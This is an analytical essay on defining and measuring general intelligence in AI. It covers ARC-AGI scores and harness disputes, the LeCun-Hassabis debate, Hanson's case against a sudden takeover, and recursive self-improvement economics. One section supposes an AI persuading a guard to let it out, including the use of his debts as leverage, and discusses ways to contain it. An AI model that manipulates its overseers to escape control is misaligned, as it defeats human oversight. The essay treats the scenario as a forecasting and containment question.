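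Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly, for the same reason as with Legg and Hutter's formula. It's also very hard to estimate how much information about a given task a language model's training data contains, when that data includes a large part of the internet, and how much of it the model has learned. Chollet therefore proposed a test that fixes the prior knowledge in advance.

### The ARC-AGI tests

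Chollet wanted a test that relies only on knowledge people are born with or acquire very early. Following a theory in developmental psychology, he lists four kinds: an expectation that objects hold together and persist, an expectation that some things act on purpose, a sense of small numbers, and a sense of basic geometry, such as inside and outside. His test could not use words, arrows or anything like chess, which some test-takers would have practised.

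In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. A hypothetical rule would be to turn the largest shape in every grid red. Every task has its own rule, so remembering the last answer doesn't help much.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

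The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 comes close to Chollet's idea of experience because it counts how many actions a player needs. The score for a level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the AI's number, with the result squared and capped at 1. According to The Decoder, the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1 percent for that level. A model that finished every level but always took 26 percent more actions than the baseline would score about 63 percent overall, so such a score doesn't have to mean that a model failed a third of the games.

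On ARC-AGI-2, the best verified score rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose from near zero to near the maximum in six months, but the result depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model keeps from one move to the next.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
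| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at release) | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In July, Alberto wrote in the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the score of 7.8 percent was scandalously low for a model that works on open problems in mathematics. He added that if the trend on the chart continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. They did so within two months, at least on the more generous harness.

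ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists GPT-6.2 on its *Results* leaderboard in November 2026 with 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 99.1 and 97.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. In September a model needed its developer's harness to score that high, so these scores are comparable to Astra's 62.7 percent only if they come from the standard harness.

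### Does the harness belong to the system?

The standard harness lets a model keep the notes it chooses to write, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for such settings after GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness had discarded that model's reasoning after every action. Chollet replied that a harness made for the benchmark is not allowed, but that general settings open to every customer are fair if the report states them clearly.

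Chollet's own definition supports this reply, because it includes a memory and a rule for updating it as parts of an intelligent system. A player who forgets his reasoning after each move can hardly learn a game, and a test under those conditions measures only part of the system. These conditions can affect the score more than reasoning effort does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7 percent in the developer's harness, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard one.

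The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies because they all play under the same conditions. But Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent come from different tests, though TNW says it had printed that comparison itself. The newer model scored eight times as high on the standard harness and 2.6 times as high with the developers' settings.

### What a high score establishes

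*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize foundation, compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With the developer's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of the levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. The result is good evidence that a machine can work out unfamiliar rules and goals from less interaction than most people need, at least in small and predictable worlds.

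ARC Prize nevertheless writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. It had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The test also measures only one kind of efficiency. Chollet's formula leaves out computing power, energy and money, though he mentions that other versions could include them. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would be $139 a game even if it covered all 135 games.

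ARC-AGI-3 measures a system's experience during the game, which corresponds to E in the formula. Prior knowledge, P, is a harder problem because nobody knows how much a system has. In 2019, Chollet wrote that developers should not use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes. Every large language model has far more than the four kinds of prior knowledge on his list, and models released after March 2026 may have practised on similar games.

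The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test by the developer Guanghan Ning, who gave several models a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Claude Opus 5 had improved enormously over Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but it gained much less on Witness. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning says these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used for training.

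The software company Agno, a vendor with an interest in the result, reports a more direct demonstration. A small Gemini model scored 37 on ARC-AGI-3 games without notes and 96 with notes from a stronger model that had learned the games. Someone who saw only the second score would think the small model was an excellent learner. The first system in the worked example, with its 950 built-in bits, would give the same false impression.

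One way to reduce prior knowledge is to train a model from scratch on only the puzzles. Vakde did this in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, using a single graphics card for an hour and a half. The model scored 44 percent on the first version of the test and 7 percent on the second. Vakde concludes that ARC is still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data, excluding language models and methods that use a lot of synthetic data or human insight. The puzzle scores don't show whether the language models learn better than his model or started with more knowledge.

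A high score is also weak evidence that a model can complete long professional tasks. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of such tasks from 11 fields, with an eight-hour limit for each. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 percent and GPT-6 Astra 9.6 percent. All the models scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores. GDPx also measures finished work, not speed of learning, so its results don't contradict those from ARC. A model can evidently learn a new game faster than most people and still fail at most of a professional's long assignments.

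Chollet's formalism wipes the system's memory between tasks, a simplification that he says could be removed, so the formula gives no credit for building on what the system learned in earlier tasks. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information. In 2026, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, still named the ability to learn from experience as a missing piece, according to The Decoder. An employer who wants an assistant that improves at the job over a year would need a test that lasts longer than a game.

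### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Chollet argues that even people, the usual standard of comparison, have general intelligence only in a limited sense. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people can climb mountains, swim and play basketball, even though humans did not evolve specifically for any of these activities. But even the fittest person alive could not survive on the surface of Venus. The mind has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule would. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions and, with more difficulty, in three, but hardly at all in four.

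LeCun went further in December 2025, telling a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people are specialized and that their generality is an illusion. His main example was chess, where people lack the memory and speed to search through many moves, so "we suck" compared with machines. He had made a similar point in a talk in Paris that February, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed.

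Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialize somewhat. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program), so its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

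LeCun and his co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that people are general even in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but say that even if brains were, finite memory, time and attention would still limit people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They write, "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

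Critics are right that Hassabis's theoretical argument doesn't show much. A patient person with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand, but at one minute per position, one second of the machine's search would take about 380 years. An ordinary computer with enough memory can also run any program, including one that learns, but nobody calls it intelligent for that reason.

But the "tiny sliver" doesn't show much either. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules for assigning a yes or a no to each set, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, and no brain or computer could store more than a tiny fraction of them. By this standard, nothing anyone could build would be general, including the systems that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend.

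Much of the dispute is therefore about what "general" means. If it means able to handle every computable task within realistic limits, people are not general, and Hassabis doesn't claim that they are. If it means able to learn a wide range of tasks, including many that evolution never prepared them for, people are general, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that humans can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Both sides could also agree that Magnus Carlsen plays chess better than nearly all people and worse than a good program.

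One question that remains after both sides agree on a meaning is how far a learner's abilities extend beyond the tasks that shaped it when time and data are limited. Hassabis's remark about chess and the 747 is better evidence on this than his remark about Turing machines, because people did invent chess and build the 747 with the brains they had. But it took many people and many generations. Chollet notes that people can do more together than alone, though he thinks that even together they fall far short of universality.

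Goldfeder and colleagues argue that breadth makes a system worse at each task, because training on one task can interfere with another and because time and computing power are limited. They cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and owed its success to its focus on that problem. On ARC, however, broad systems have so far done better, scoring over 98 percent on the first version against 44 percent for Vakde's specialist. They also cost far more to train, so a specialist may well be the better choice only on a very small budget, such as 67 cents.

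Hassabis and LeCun also disagree about what today's methods can achieve, but less than the exchange in December suggests. A month later, Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis as saying that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, though he thought AGI was possible within five years. LeCun expected that language models would never reach it.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. A system would qualify if it could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure this intelligence by how fast the system acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call such a system general, and they don't want to use human performance as the standard.

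The new name still implies generality, because a system that could learn to beat people at anything they do would be broader than many definitions of AGI require. Goldfeder and colleagues sum up their view by saying that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. In Chollet's terms, this is a claim about skill programs. One learning system could still produce both programs, and it would be natural to call that system general.

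Speed of learning is also ambiguous, because it can be measured in time or in the number of examples needed. Suppose a machine learns to sort parcels from 10,000 examples in one minute, and a person learns it from 100 examples in an afternoon. The machine takes less time, but the person needs a hundredth of the examples. Which matters more depends on the task. Time matters more in sorting parcels, since examples are plentiful. The number of examples matters more in surgery, since a surgeon who needed to operate on 10,000 patients to become competent would harm many of them while learning.

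Unlike Chollet, Goldfeder and colleagues don't correct for prior knowledge. A system that already has the solution to a new task adapts immediately and gets the top score for speed. This measure is reasonable for a buyer who only wants the work done soon. A forecaster who wants to know how the system will handle really unfamiliar tasks would also have to find out what it already knew.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work, because an evaluator would have to test an ever-growing set of tasks. But testing adaptation has the same problem, because a system may learn games quickly and languages slowly, and an evaluator can only find out by trying both. Their own definition also covers only tasks with "utility", a term they leave open, so whoever decides what is useful also chooses the tasks and their weights.

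### One ability or another average?

Chollet's formula also averages over tasks, giving each a value ω that he acknowledges is subjective, so the problem of task weighting returns. Even when tasks count equally, the ranking of learners can depend on what is averaged. Suppose Anna learns a new board game after 10 attempts and a new song after 40, while Ben needs 20 attempts for each. Anna needs 25 attempts on average and Ben 20, so Ben seems to be the better learner. But Chollet averages efficiency, which is roughly one divided by the experience needed. Anna's average is then 0.0625 and Ben's is 0.05, so Anna comes out ahead.

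Chollet's definition is still better than average performance for anyone interested in future tasks, because it tries to remove the effect of preparation from a score. But the well-read woman who needs months to master new software would rank low on efficiency for that task, even though her employer may care more about what she knows. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word.

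An average could still reflect a single ability. If a system uses the same learning method in every task, improving that method should speed up learning in all of them. The ARC leaderboard gives this idea some support. Among the models listed from October 7 to November 20, 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the same four rank highest on both tests, in the same order.

The same list shows that the order of the models reveals little about how high they score. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored about 10 points higher on the first test and 95 points higher on the second. The larger gap on the second test may come partly from the squared scoring and partly from differences in how much each company trained its model for interactive games. Even so, anyone who had judged Inkling's ability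 to learn only by its score on the grid puzzles would have expected it to do far better in the games than it did.

Grids and games are also much closer to each other than either is to persuasion. In a game, the player makes a move, sees the result at once and can try again under the same rules. Someone learning to persuade may wait weeks to find out whether a listener changed her mind, and the next listener will be different. To show that one learning ability covers both games and persuasion, researchers would have to give systems equal practice at persuading people and check whether those that learn games fastest also improve fastest at persuasion.

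## The charge that "intelligence" only means being good at things

People who expect a system that learns games quickly to become good at persuasion too often give its intelligence as the reason. According to the shorthand critique, this is not a reason, because "intelligent" is only short for "good at things". Critics who say this may be making any of three complaints, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

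One complaint is that the word explains nothing. To defend it, someone has to show that calling a program intelligent rules something out.

A bolder complaint is that the abilities we call intelligence share no common mechanism. A good kitchen may have sharp knives, a hot oven and plenty of light, but its goodness isn't what sharpens the knives or heats the oven. To answer this complaint, a defender has to find a common mechanism, or at least good evidence of one.

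The complaint that matters most to forecasters is that people call a system "intelligent" because of its test scores, then take that label as reason enough to expect success at tasks nobody has tested. That can be a mistake even if the tested abilities share a mechanism, because the mechanism may contribute little to the new task.

### "Magic" in place of "intelligence"

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, XiXiDu suggests two ways to test whether the word "intelligence" adds anything to a sentence. The first is to delete it. One sample sentence describes an AI that uses its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so takes over the world. Without the mention of intelligence, a reader still expects the same events. The second is to replace the word with "magic". XiXiDu thinks that saying superhuman magic could get hold of robot arms over the internet conveys as much knowledge as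 saying superhuman intelligence could.

A commenter replied that "intelligent" can explain a success in the same way "fast" can, by ruling out other causes. If a cheetah won a race because it was fast, it didn't win because of a head start or because its rivals weren't trying. Similarly, if General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent, he didn't win because he had more men, better guns or good luck. Both explanations are informative even before we ask about the cheetah's muscles or the general's brain.

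The reply is right that the word can carry information. But we can time the cheetah again tomorrow, whereas a general's intelligence is harder to tell apart from his luck. Another commenter imagined a general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row, which one ordinary general in sixteen would do by chance. If half of all generals are so good that they always win, the probability that he is one of them is 16/17, or 94 percent. If only one general in a hundred is that good, the probability is 14 percent. His victories also don't show that he would be good at anything else. The same commenter suspected that commanding an army and playing chess require little of the same knowledge.

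The commenter who defended the word "intelligent" compared people with dogs. Reading Clausewitz's *On War* to a dog won't make it a good general, and a dog would be no better as a chess player, mathematician or chef. The commenter argued that people can't have evolved separate abilities for chess and submarine warfare, so something more general must explain why they beat dogs at both. The commenter expected an AI to beat people for the same reason.

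This is good evidence that people have something general that dogs lack, but it doesn't show how much people would gain from having more of it. Learning to read would help someone with law, chemistry and cooking from recipes, but a fluent reader who learned to read twice as fast would gain far less. The gains from more general ability may likewise be large at a dog's level and shrink in the human range. Only data on people or machines well above the human average could settle that.

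### One sentence about a guard

Suppose a guard controls an AI system's connection to the outside world, and someone predicts, "The AI will talk the guard into letting it out, because it is far more intelligent than he is." The forecast stays the same if we delete the reason, or if we say instead that the AI has far more magic than the guard. The reason does rule out a few explanations, such as a drunk guard pressing the wrong button. But we can't learn from it how often the AI would succeed, with which guards, or what might stop it.

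In *Taboo Your Words*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) offers a more useful test, borrowed from a party game in which players have to describe something without using its name. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. When they have to avoid the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, Barry says that nobody hears anything, and they no longer disagree.

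The same method can also reveal a hidden disagreement. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years. He suspects they would discover that they expected quite different things if they had to describe what they expected to see without words like "computers" or "think". He advises people to describe what an observer would see and what happens inside the thing, rather than starting with a definition of the troublesome word or using a synonym. His follow-up, *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, adds that people should picture the details as though for the first time, so that they describe a baseball bat as a long wooden rod with a narrow end for the hands.

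Below, we replace "it is far more intelligent" in the sentence about the guard with each of the four senses of the word, and then with a description of how the AI might do it.

| The AI will persuade the guard because... | What someone would need to show |
|---|---|
| its average score on a list of tests is higher than his | that the list gives enough weight to persuasion |
| it does well on tests, and systems that do well on them usually persuade well too | a correlation across many similar systems |
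| it needs less practice than he does to learn new tasks | that it has practised on people, or gets several tries |
| it usually reaches its goals, even when people resist | a record of such successes |
| it has studied thousands of frauds, knows about his debts and can compare fifty replies before sending one | that each advantage raises its success rate |

The last version is the most useful to anyone who wants to keep the AI in. They can hide the guard's debts from it, replace him every hour or limit the number of drafts, and run trials to see what works. The first version is the weakest because a high average may have no bearing on guards. Readers could easily miss this while the sentence still contained the word "intelligent".

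A forecast doesn't always need a mechanism. Anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting a single move. But that forecast is based on thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players. A similar record of AI systems and guards would justify the sentence even if nobody knew how the systems did it.

### Hanson's argument against a sudden takeover

Yudkowsky has long warned of an intelligence explosion. His main opponent on this is Robin Hanson, the economist who thinks that independent modules could produce a g factor. The two debated the idea at length in late 2008, and Hanson (2011) parodied it in *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagines someone who discovers a theory of how to make things better. She uses it to improve her health, wealth and work habits, and then the theory itself. After a few rounds she is so much better at everything that she can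 win any election, or raise an army and conquer the world.

Nobody worries about runaway growth in "betterness", since nobody expects one theory to explain better hair, better jokes and better investments. Hanson thinks people who worry about a machine that makes itself more intelligent use "intelligence" to mean much the same as his "betterness", or at least mental betterness.

Together with two later essays, the parody gives an argument in four steps:

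1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. This ability comes from many separate modules, each useful for some tasks.
3. So there is no one place to improve it.
4. So no single project can improve so much faster than everyone else that it takes over the world.

The definition comes from *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), Hanson's review of Bostrom's book. "Foom" is a nickname for an explosion in which one small project overtakes the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Hanson objects only to the idea that one project could overtake everyone else. He doesn't deny that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks, or that they may greatly speed up economic growth.

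A module is a part of a brain or a program that does a particular kind of job. Hanson writes that evolution has filled the brain with well-honed modules, and that most tasks need several of them at once. Programmers have likewise built up large libraries of software piece by piece. In *Irreducible Detail*, he compares intelligence with other fields where no simple theory can replace knowledge of many particular facts. For example, there seems to be no general way to break every code, so code-breakers have to know a lot about particular codes and their weaknesses. If a cheap and simple theory could predict share prices, many people would trade on it, and their trading would remove the profit.

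If ability is spread over thousands of modules, improving it broadly means improving a great many of them. Hanson considers it very hard to improve many different abilities together, except by removing something that restricts them all. For example, a drug that impairs someone's thinking harms all their mental abilities at once, so taking it away improves them all. In 2010 he made the same point about cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organized the city, yet nobody fears that a genius will discover the theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to enslave everybody else. Cities work well because people have got many details right.

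The last step is to compare one project with the rest of the world. If a project does a thousandth of the world's AI research, it must become about a thousand times as productive as everyone else to match their combined output. Better software may well help its owners write still better software, but it also helps rivals who buy or copy it. A project can keep its discoveries secret, but then it can't earn money by selling them. Hanson compares a lone project inventing superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000 forging "industry" by himself, when industry really needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

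### The objection that betterness is different

A commenter on the 2011 essay objected that the parody proves nothing. The commenter argued that a theory of betterness is incoherent because no single mechanism could improve a cup of tea, a car, a planet and a girlfriend. But one mechanism might well produce all kinds of intelligent behaviour, the commenter said, and improving it would raise performance in general. Hanson answered that a complete theory of intelligence would be more or less a complete theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but probably wouldn't add much power. The commenter complained that Hanson had used the empty concept again.

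The commenter was right that intelligence is more likely than betterness to have a common mechanism. Tea and cars have almost nothing in common, whereas all of a person's mental abilities depend on one brain whose cells change as it learns. But the possibility of such a mechanism is no reason to expect an explosion, and Hanson had asked only for clearer signs that there was a powerful theory to find. In 2011 nobody could show him a machine whose abilities all improved together.

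His argument also has a gap between its second and third steps. Even if a mind consists of thousands of separate modules, the same process may produce them all. Improving that process would then improve every module, just as a better saw improves all the chairs, doors and window frames a workshop makes.

### Can a generalist match a specialist?

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) accepts that general intelligence is possible but questions whether a system with many abilities could do any one job as well as a system built for that job. From the beginning of AI research, people had expected general systems but got narrow ones, so someone who was optimistic in 1956 should have become less optimistic by 2014.

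The essay makes the idea precise by scoring systems from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence. A system's power is the product of its three scores, so a very low score in one area greatly reduces it. Suppose systems scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist with a social score of 100 is the most powerful despite its two low scores.

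One could try to join that specialist to another with a spatial score of 100. If each kept its skill, the pair would score (100, 100, 5) and have a power of 50,000, twenty times that of either one alone. The essay instead assumes that different minds are hard to connect and that the pair would lose much of its skill, scoring only (21, 21, 5). Its power would then be 2,205, less than either specialist has alone, so the two are better off apart. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of the assumed loss.

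One commenter on the essay pointed out that people learn chemical engineering and programming even though evolution never produced a species specialized in either. The essay's author replied that most animals are very specialized, and that people do well because even a little understanding and planning helps a lot. Another commenter proposed that general intelligence might be an ability to acquire skills by building a specialized module for each new task.

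The evidence now points in the opposite direction from the evidence in 2014. The same language models write programs, translate letters and explain tax forms, and on the ARC puzzles they have outscored a small model trained only on those puzzles. An optimist who lost confidence after decades of narrow systems should have regained some of it. Specialized systems still win at many things, including chess, and they don't have to be general to be dangerous. An AI that can talk its way past the guard is dangerous even if it can't plan a chemistry experiment. The essay ends by suggesting that the most dangerous AI might have only a bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

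### Alexander's defence of the word

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the word "intelligence" in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that people can talk about an intelligence explosion without being Platonists, who would believe in a perfect essence of intelligence apart from any actual mind. To him, concepts such as intelligence and bodily strength are bundles of useful correlations. If Mike Tyson is the better boxer and Arnold Schwarzenegger lifts more, there may be no answer to who is stronger, and the same goes for whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven.

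Alexander then argues that mental abilities are correlated enough for such a word. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT correlate at 0.72, nearly as high as the 0.76 for grip strength in people's two hands. He also mentions that Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. It is reasonable to be surprised that the world's best chess player had an IQ no higher than some professors, or that someone who stood out only for chess was in the top one percent. If the best player among a billion people is six standard deviations above average at chess, we'd expect an IQ of about 135 if chess ability and IQ correlate at 0.4. With that correlation, an outstanding chess player probably has an above-average IQ, but probably not an equally outstanding one.

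Such correlations have ordinary causes. Hormones, health and exercise affect all of a person's muscles. Schooling, nutrition, illness and genes affect many mental abilities. Across species, Alexander reports, general ability depends largely on the number of neurons and, to a lesser extent, on a long childhood. GPT-4 is better than GPT-3 at both halves of the SAT.

His third argument is that the idea of intelligence has been useful to people who build AI. For years, sophisticated researchers thought the idea was naive, like believing that a car is made of horsepower and that with enough of it you could do without pistons and spark plugs. They expected real progress to come from linguists who worked on language and neuroscientists who worked on vision. OpenAI instead put more and more computing power and data into one large network, and it worked. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition,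 joked that his own system improved every time he fired a linguist. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this pattern the Bitter Lesson: general methods with more computing power keep beating clever attempts to build human understanding into a program.

Alexander concludes that the idea of an intelligence explosion makes sense. If steroids were kept in a box with a lid so tight that only a strong person could open it, anyone strong enough could take them and become even stronger. Similarly, people were once clever enough to invent writing, which let them pass on what they knew and become cleverer in practice. An AI better than people at designing chips could be used to build larger AIs.

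If "intelligence" names a bundle of correlated abilities, it lets us guess one ability from another, which "magic" does not. That is a good answer to the complaint that the word explains nothing. The success of large networks is also evidence of a common mechanism. But the bundle does not include every ability. Tyson's strength is no reason to expect him to win a marathon, where his weight would slow him down, and SAT scores may be no better a guide to whether someone can talk their way past guards.

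The steroids example only makes the idea of an explosion plausible, and Alexander claims no more than that. Suppose opening the first box takes a strength of 100 and the steroids bring the person up to 120. If the next box needs 110, she can open it and go on, but if it needs 130, she stops there, a little stronger than before. A forecast of an explosion therefore depends on how quickly the lids get tighter.

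### One training method, many abilities

In 2014, Hanson thought that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". By 2025, GPT-5 had reached the level of a well-educated adult in some of the abilities profiled by Hendrycks and colleagues, though not in others. Hanson's forecast was much too slow for the abilities where GPT-5 had reached that level.

More importantly for his argument, programmers didn't write a module for each ability. They trained one network on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained it further to give useful answers. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten components in that profile improved. This is strong evidence against the claim that there is no one place to improve intelligence, because the training process was such a place.

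A later change in training supports the same conclusion. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The timing doesn't prove that the new training caused the faster gains, since laboratories were also spending more. The training also works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and benchmarks contain many such questions.

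Hanson could defend the claim that intelligence consists of many modules. A trained network may well contain thousands of specialized tools that nobody designed, such as one for French verbs and another for long division. He could add that the training text contains the detail he said nobody could do without, because millions of people wrote it down over centuries, and that a model trained on it has not found a simple theory to replace that detail. That would also help explain why the model's abilities are so uneven, and strongest where people have written the most.

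Hanson could also point to hardware, since he wrote in 2014 that good software ideas mostly have to wait for cheaper computers. If a shortage of computing power was holding back many abilities at once, ending it would be like stopping the drug in his exception. But in that case the exception was more important than the rule, because the shortage took years to end and nearly everything improved during that time.

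These defences save all or most of the second step of his argument, but not the third. Even if a network contains thousands of tools, its owners can still improve them together if one training process makes them all.

### Has any project pulled away?

The last step has done better. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and that the lead had changed hands 17 times by early summer 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

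This count overstates the competition a little, because it includes times when a company beat its own record. The first five reasoning models to set a record in Epoch AI's list were o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. All but Gemini are OpenAI's, so only two of the four changes moved the lead between companies, first from OpenAI to Google and then back.

Followers haven't fallen far behind the leaders either. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Another Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14.

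But it isn't much evidence for the rest of Hanson's argument. He expected projects to stay close together because intelligence has too many parts for any project to improve quickly. They seem to have stayed close partly for the opposite reason. A single method improves many abilities, which makes it worth copying, and rivals can learn it from published papers, one another's products and employees who change jobs.

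The most serious test may also still lie ahead. In Bostrom's scenario, a project pulls away only after its system has begun to do most of the work of improving itself, so frequent changes of lead before that point don't rule out a breakaway after it. The index can't show a model that its owner keeps secret. And a lead of a few months could mean a much larger gap in points if progress became faster. At 14 points a year, a four-month lead is less than 5 points. At ten times that speed, it would be about 47, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Followers who copied the method would speed up as well, but four months later.

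### How strong is the feedback?

Whether progress will speed up like that depends on how much each improvement in AI helps people and machines make the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work this out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their main question is about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. They avoid the word "intelligence" in that question.

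Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. For example, the computing power needed to match GPT-2 on one basic measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better efficiency often makes the next discovery harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. It also makes models more capable, and more capable models help with research.

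Let s be the percentage by which the pace of discovery changes through the direct effect when efficiency rises by one percent. Let c be the percentage gain in capability from the same rise, and r the percentage gain in the pace of discovery from one percent more capability. Progress speeds up by itself if

s + c × r > 1.

Suppose s is 0.3, c is 0.8 and r is 0.5, which gives a total of 0.7. When efficiency doubles, improvement per year rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62. This is less than double, so yearly percentage growth slows. If r were 1 instead, the total would be 1.1, improvement per year would rise by a factor of 2.14, and growth would speed up. These numbers are invented, but they show that AI can help a great deal with AI research without setting off an explosion. In Alexander's example, the steroids work, but the lids get tighter faster than the person gets stronger.

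I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because discoveries may get harder and progress may be limited by something else, such as computing power. In older industries from farming to semiconductors, each further gain has required more research effort than the last. A model that suggests a thousand good experiments a day is of limited use to a laboratory with enough computing power to run ten.

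Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one extra point on the Epoch index must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent for progress to keep speeding up by itself. Since the arrival of coding agents, the actual figure has been about 9 percent. If the gains compound over 14 points, roughly a year's progress, 9 percent a point multiplies productivity by 3.3, while 15 percent would multiply it by 7.1. But they find that the actual figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

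The 9 percent is a rough estimate from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. In a research note published by METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider several possible brakes, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

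In the model, some abilities can improve faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding ways to train models more cheaply, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The loop could speed up progress in the narrow ones while an AI's skill at negotiating or nursing hardly changed. They also consider a narrower case, in which AI gets very good at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but not others, and the loop stalls.

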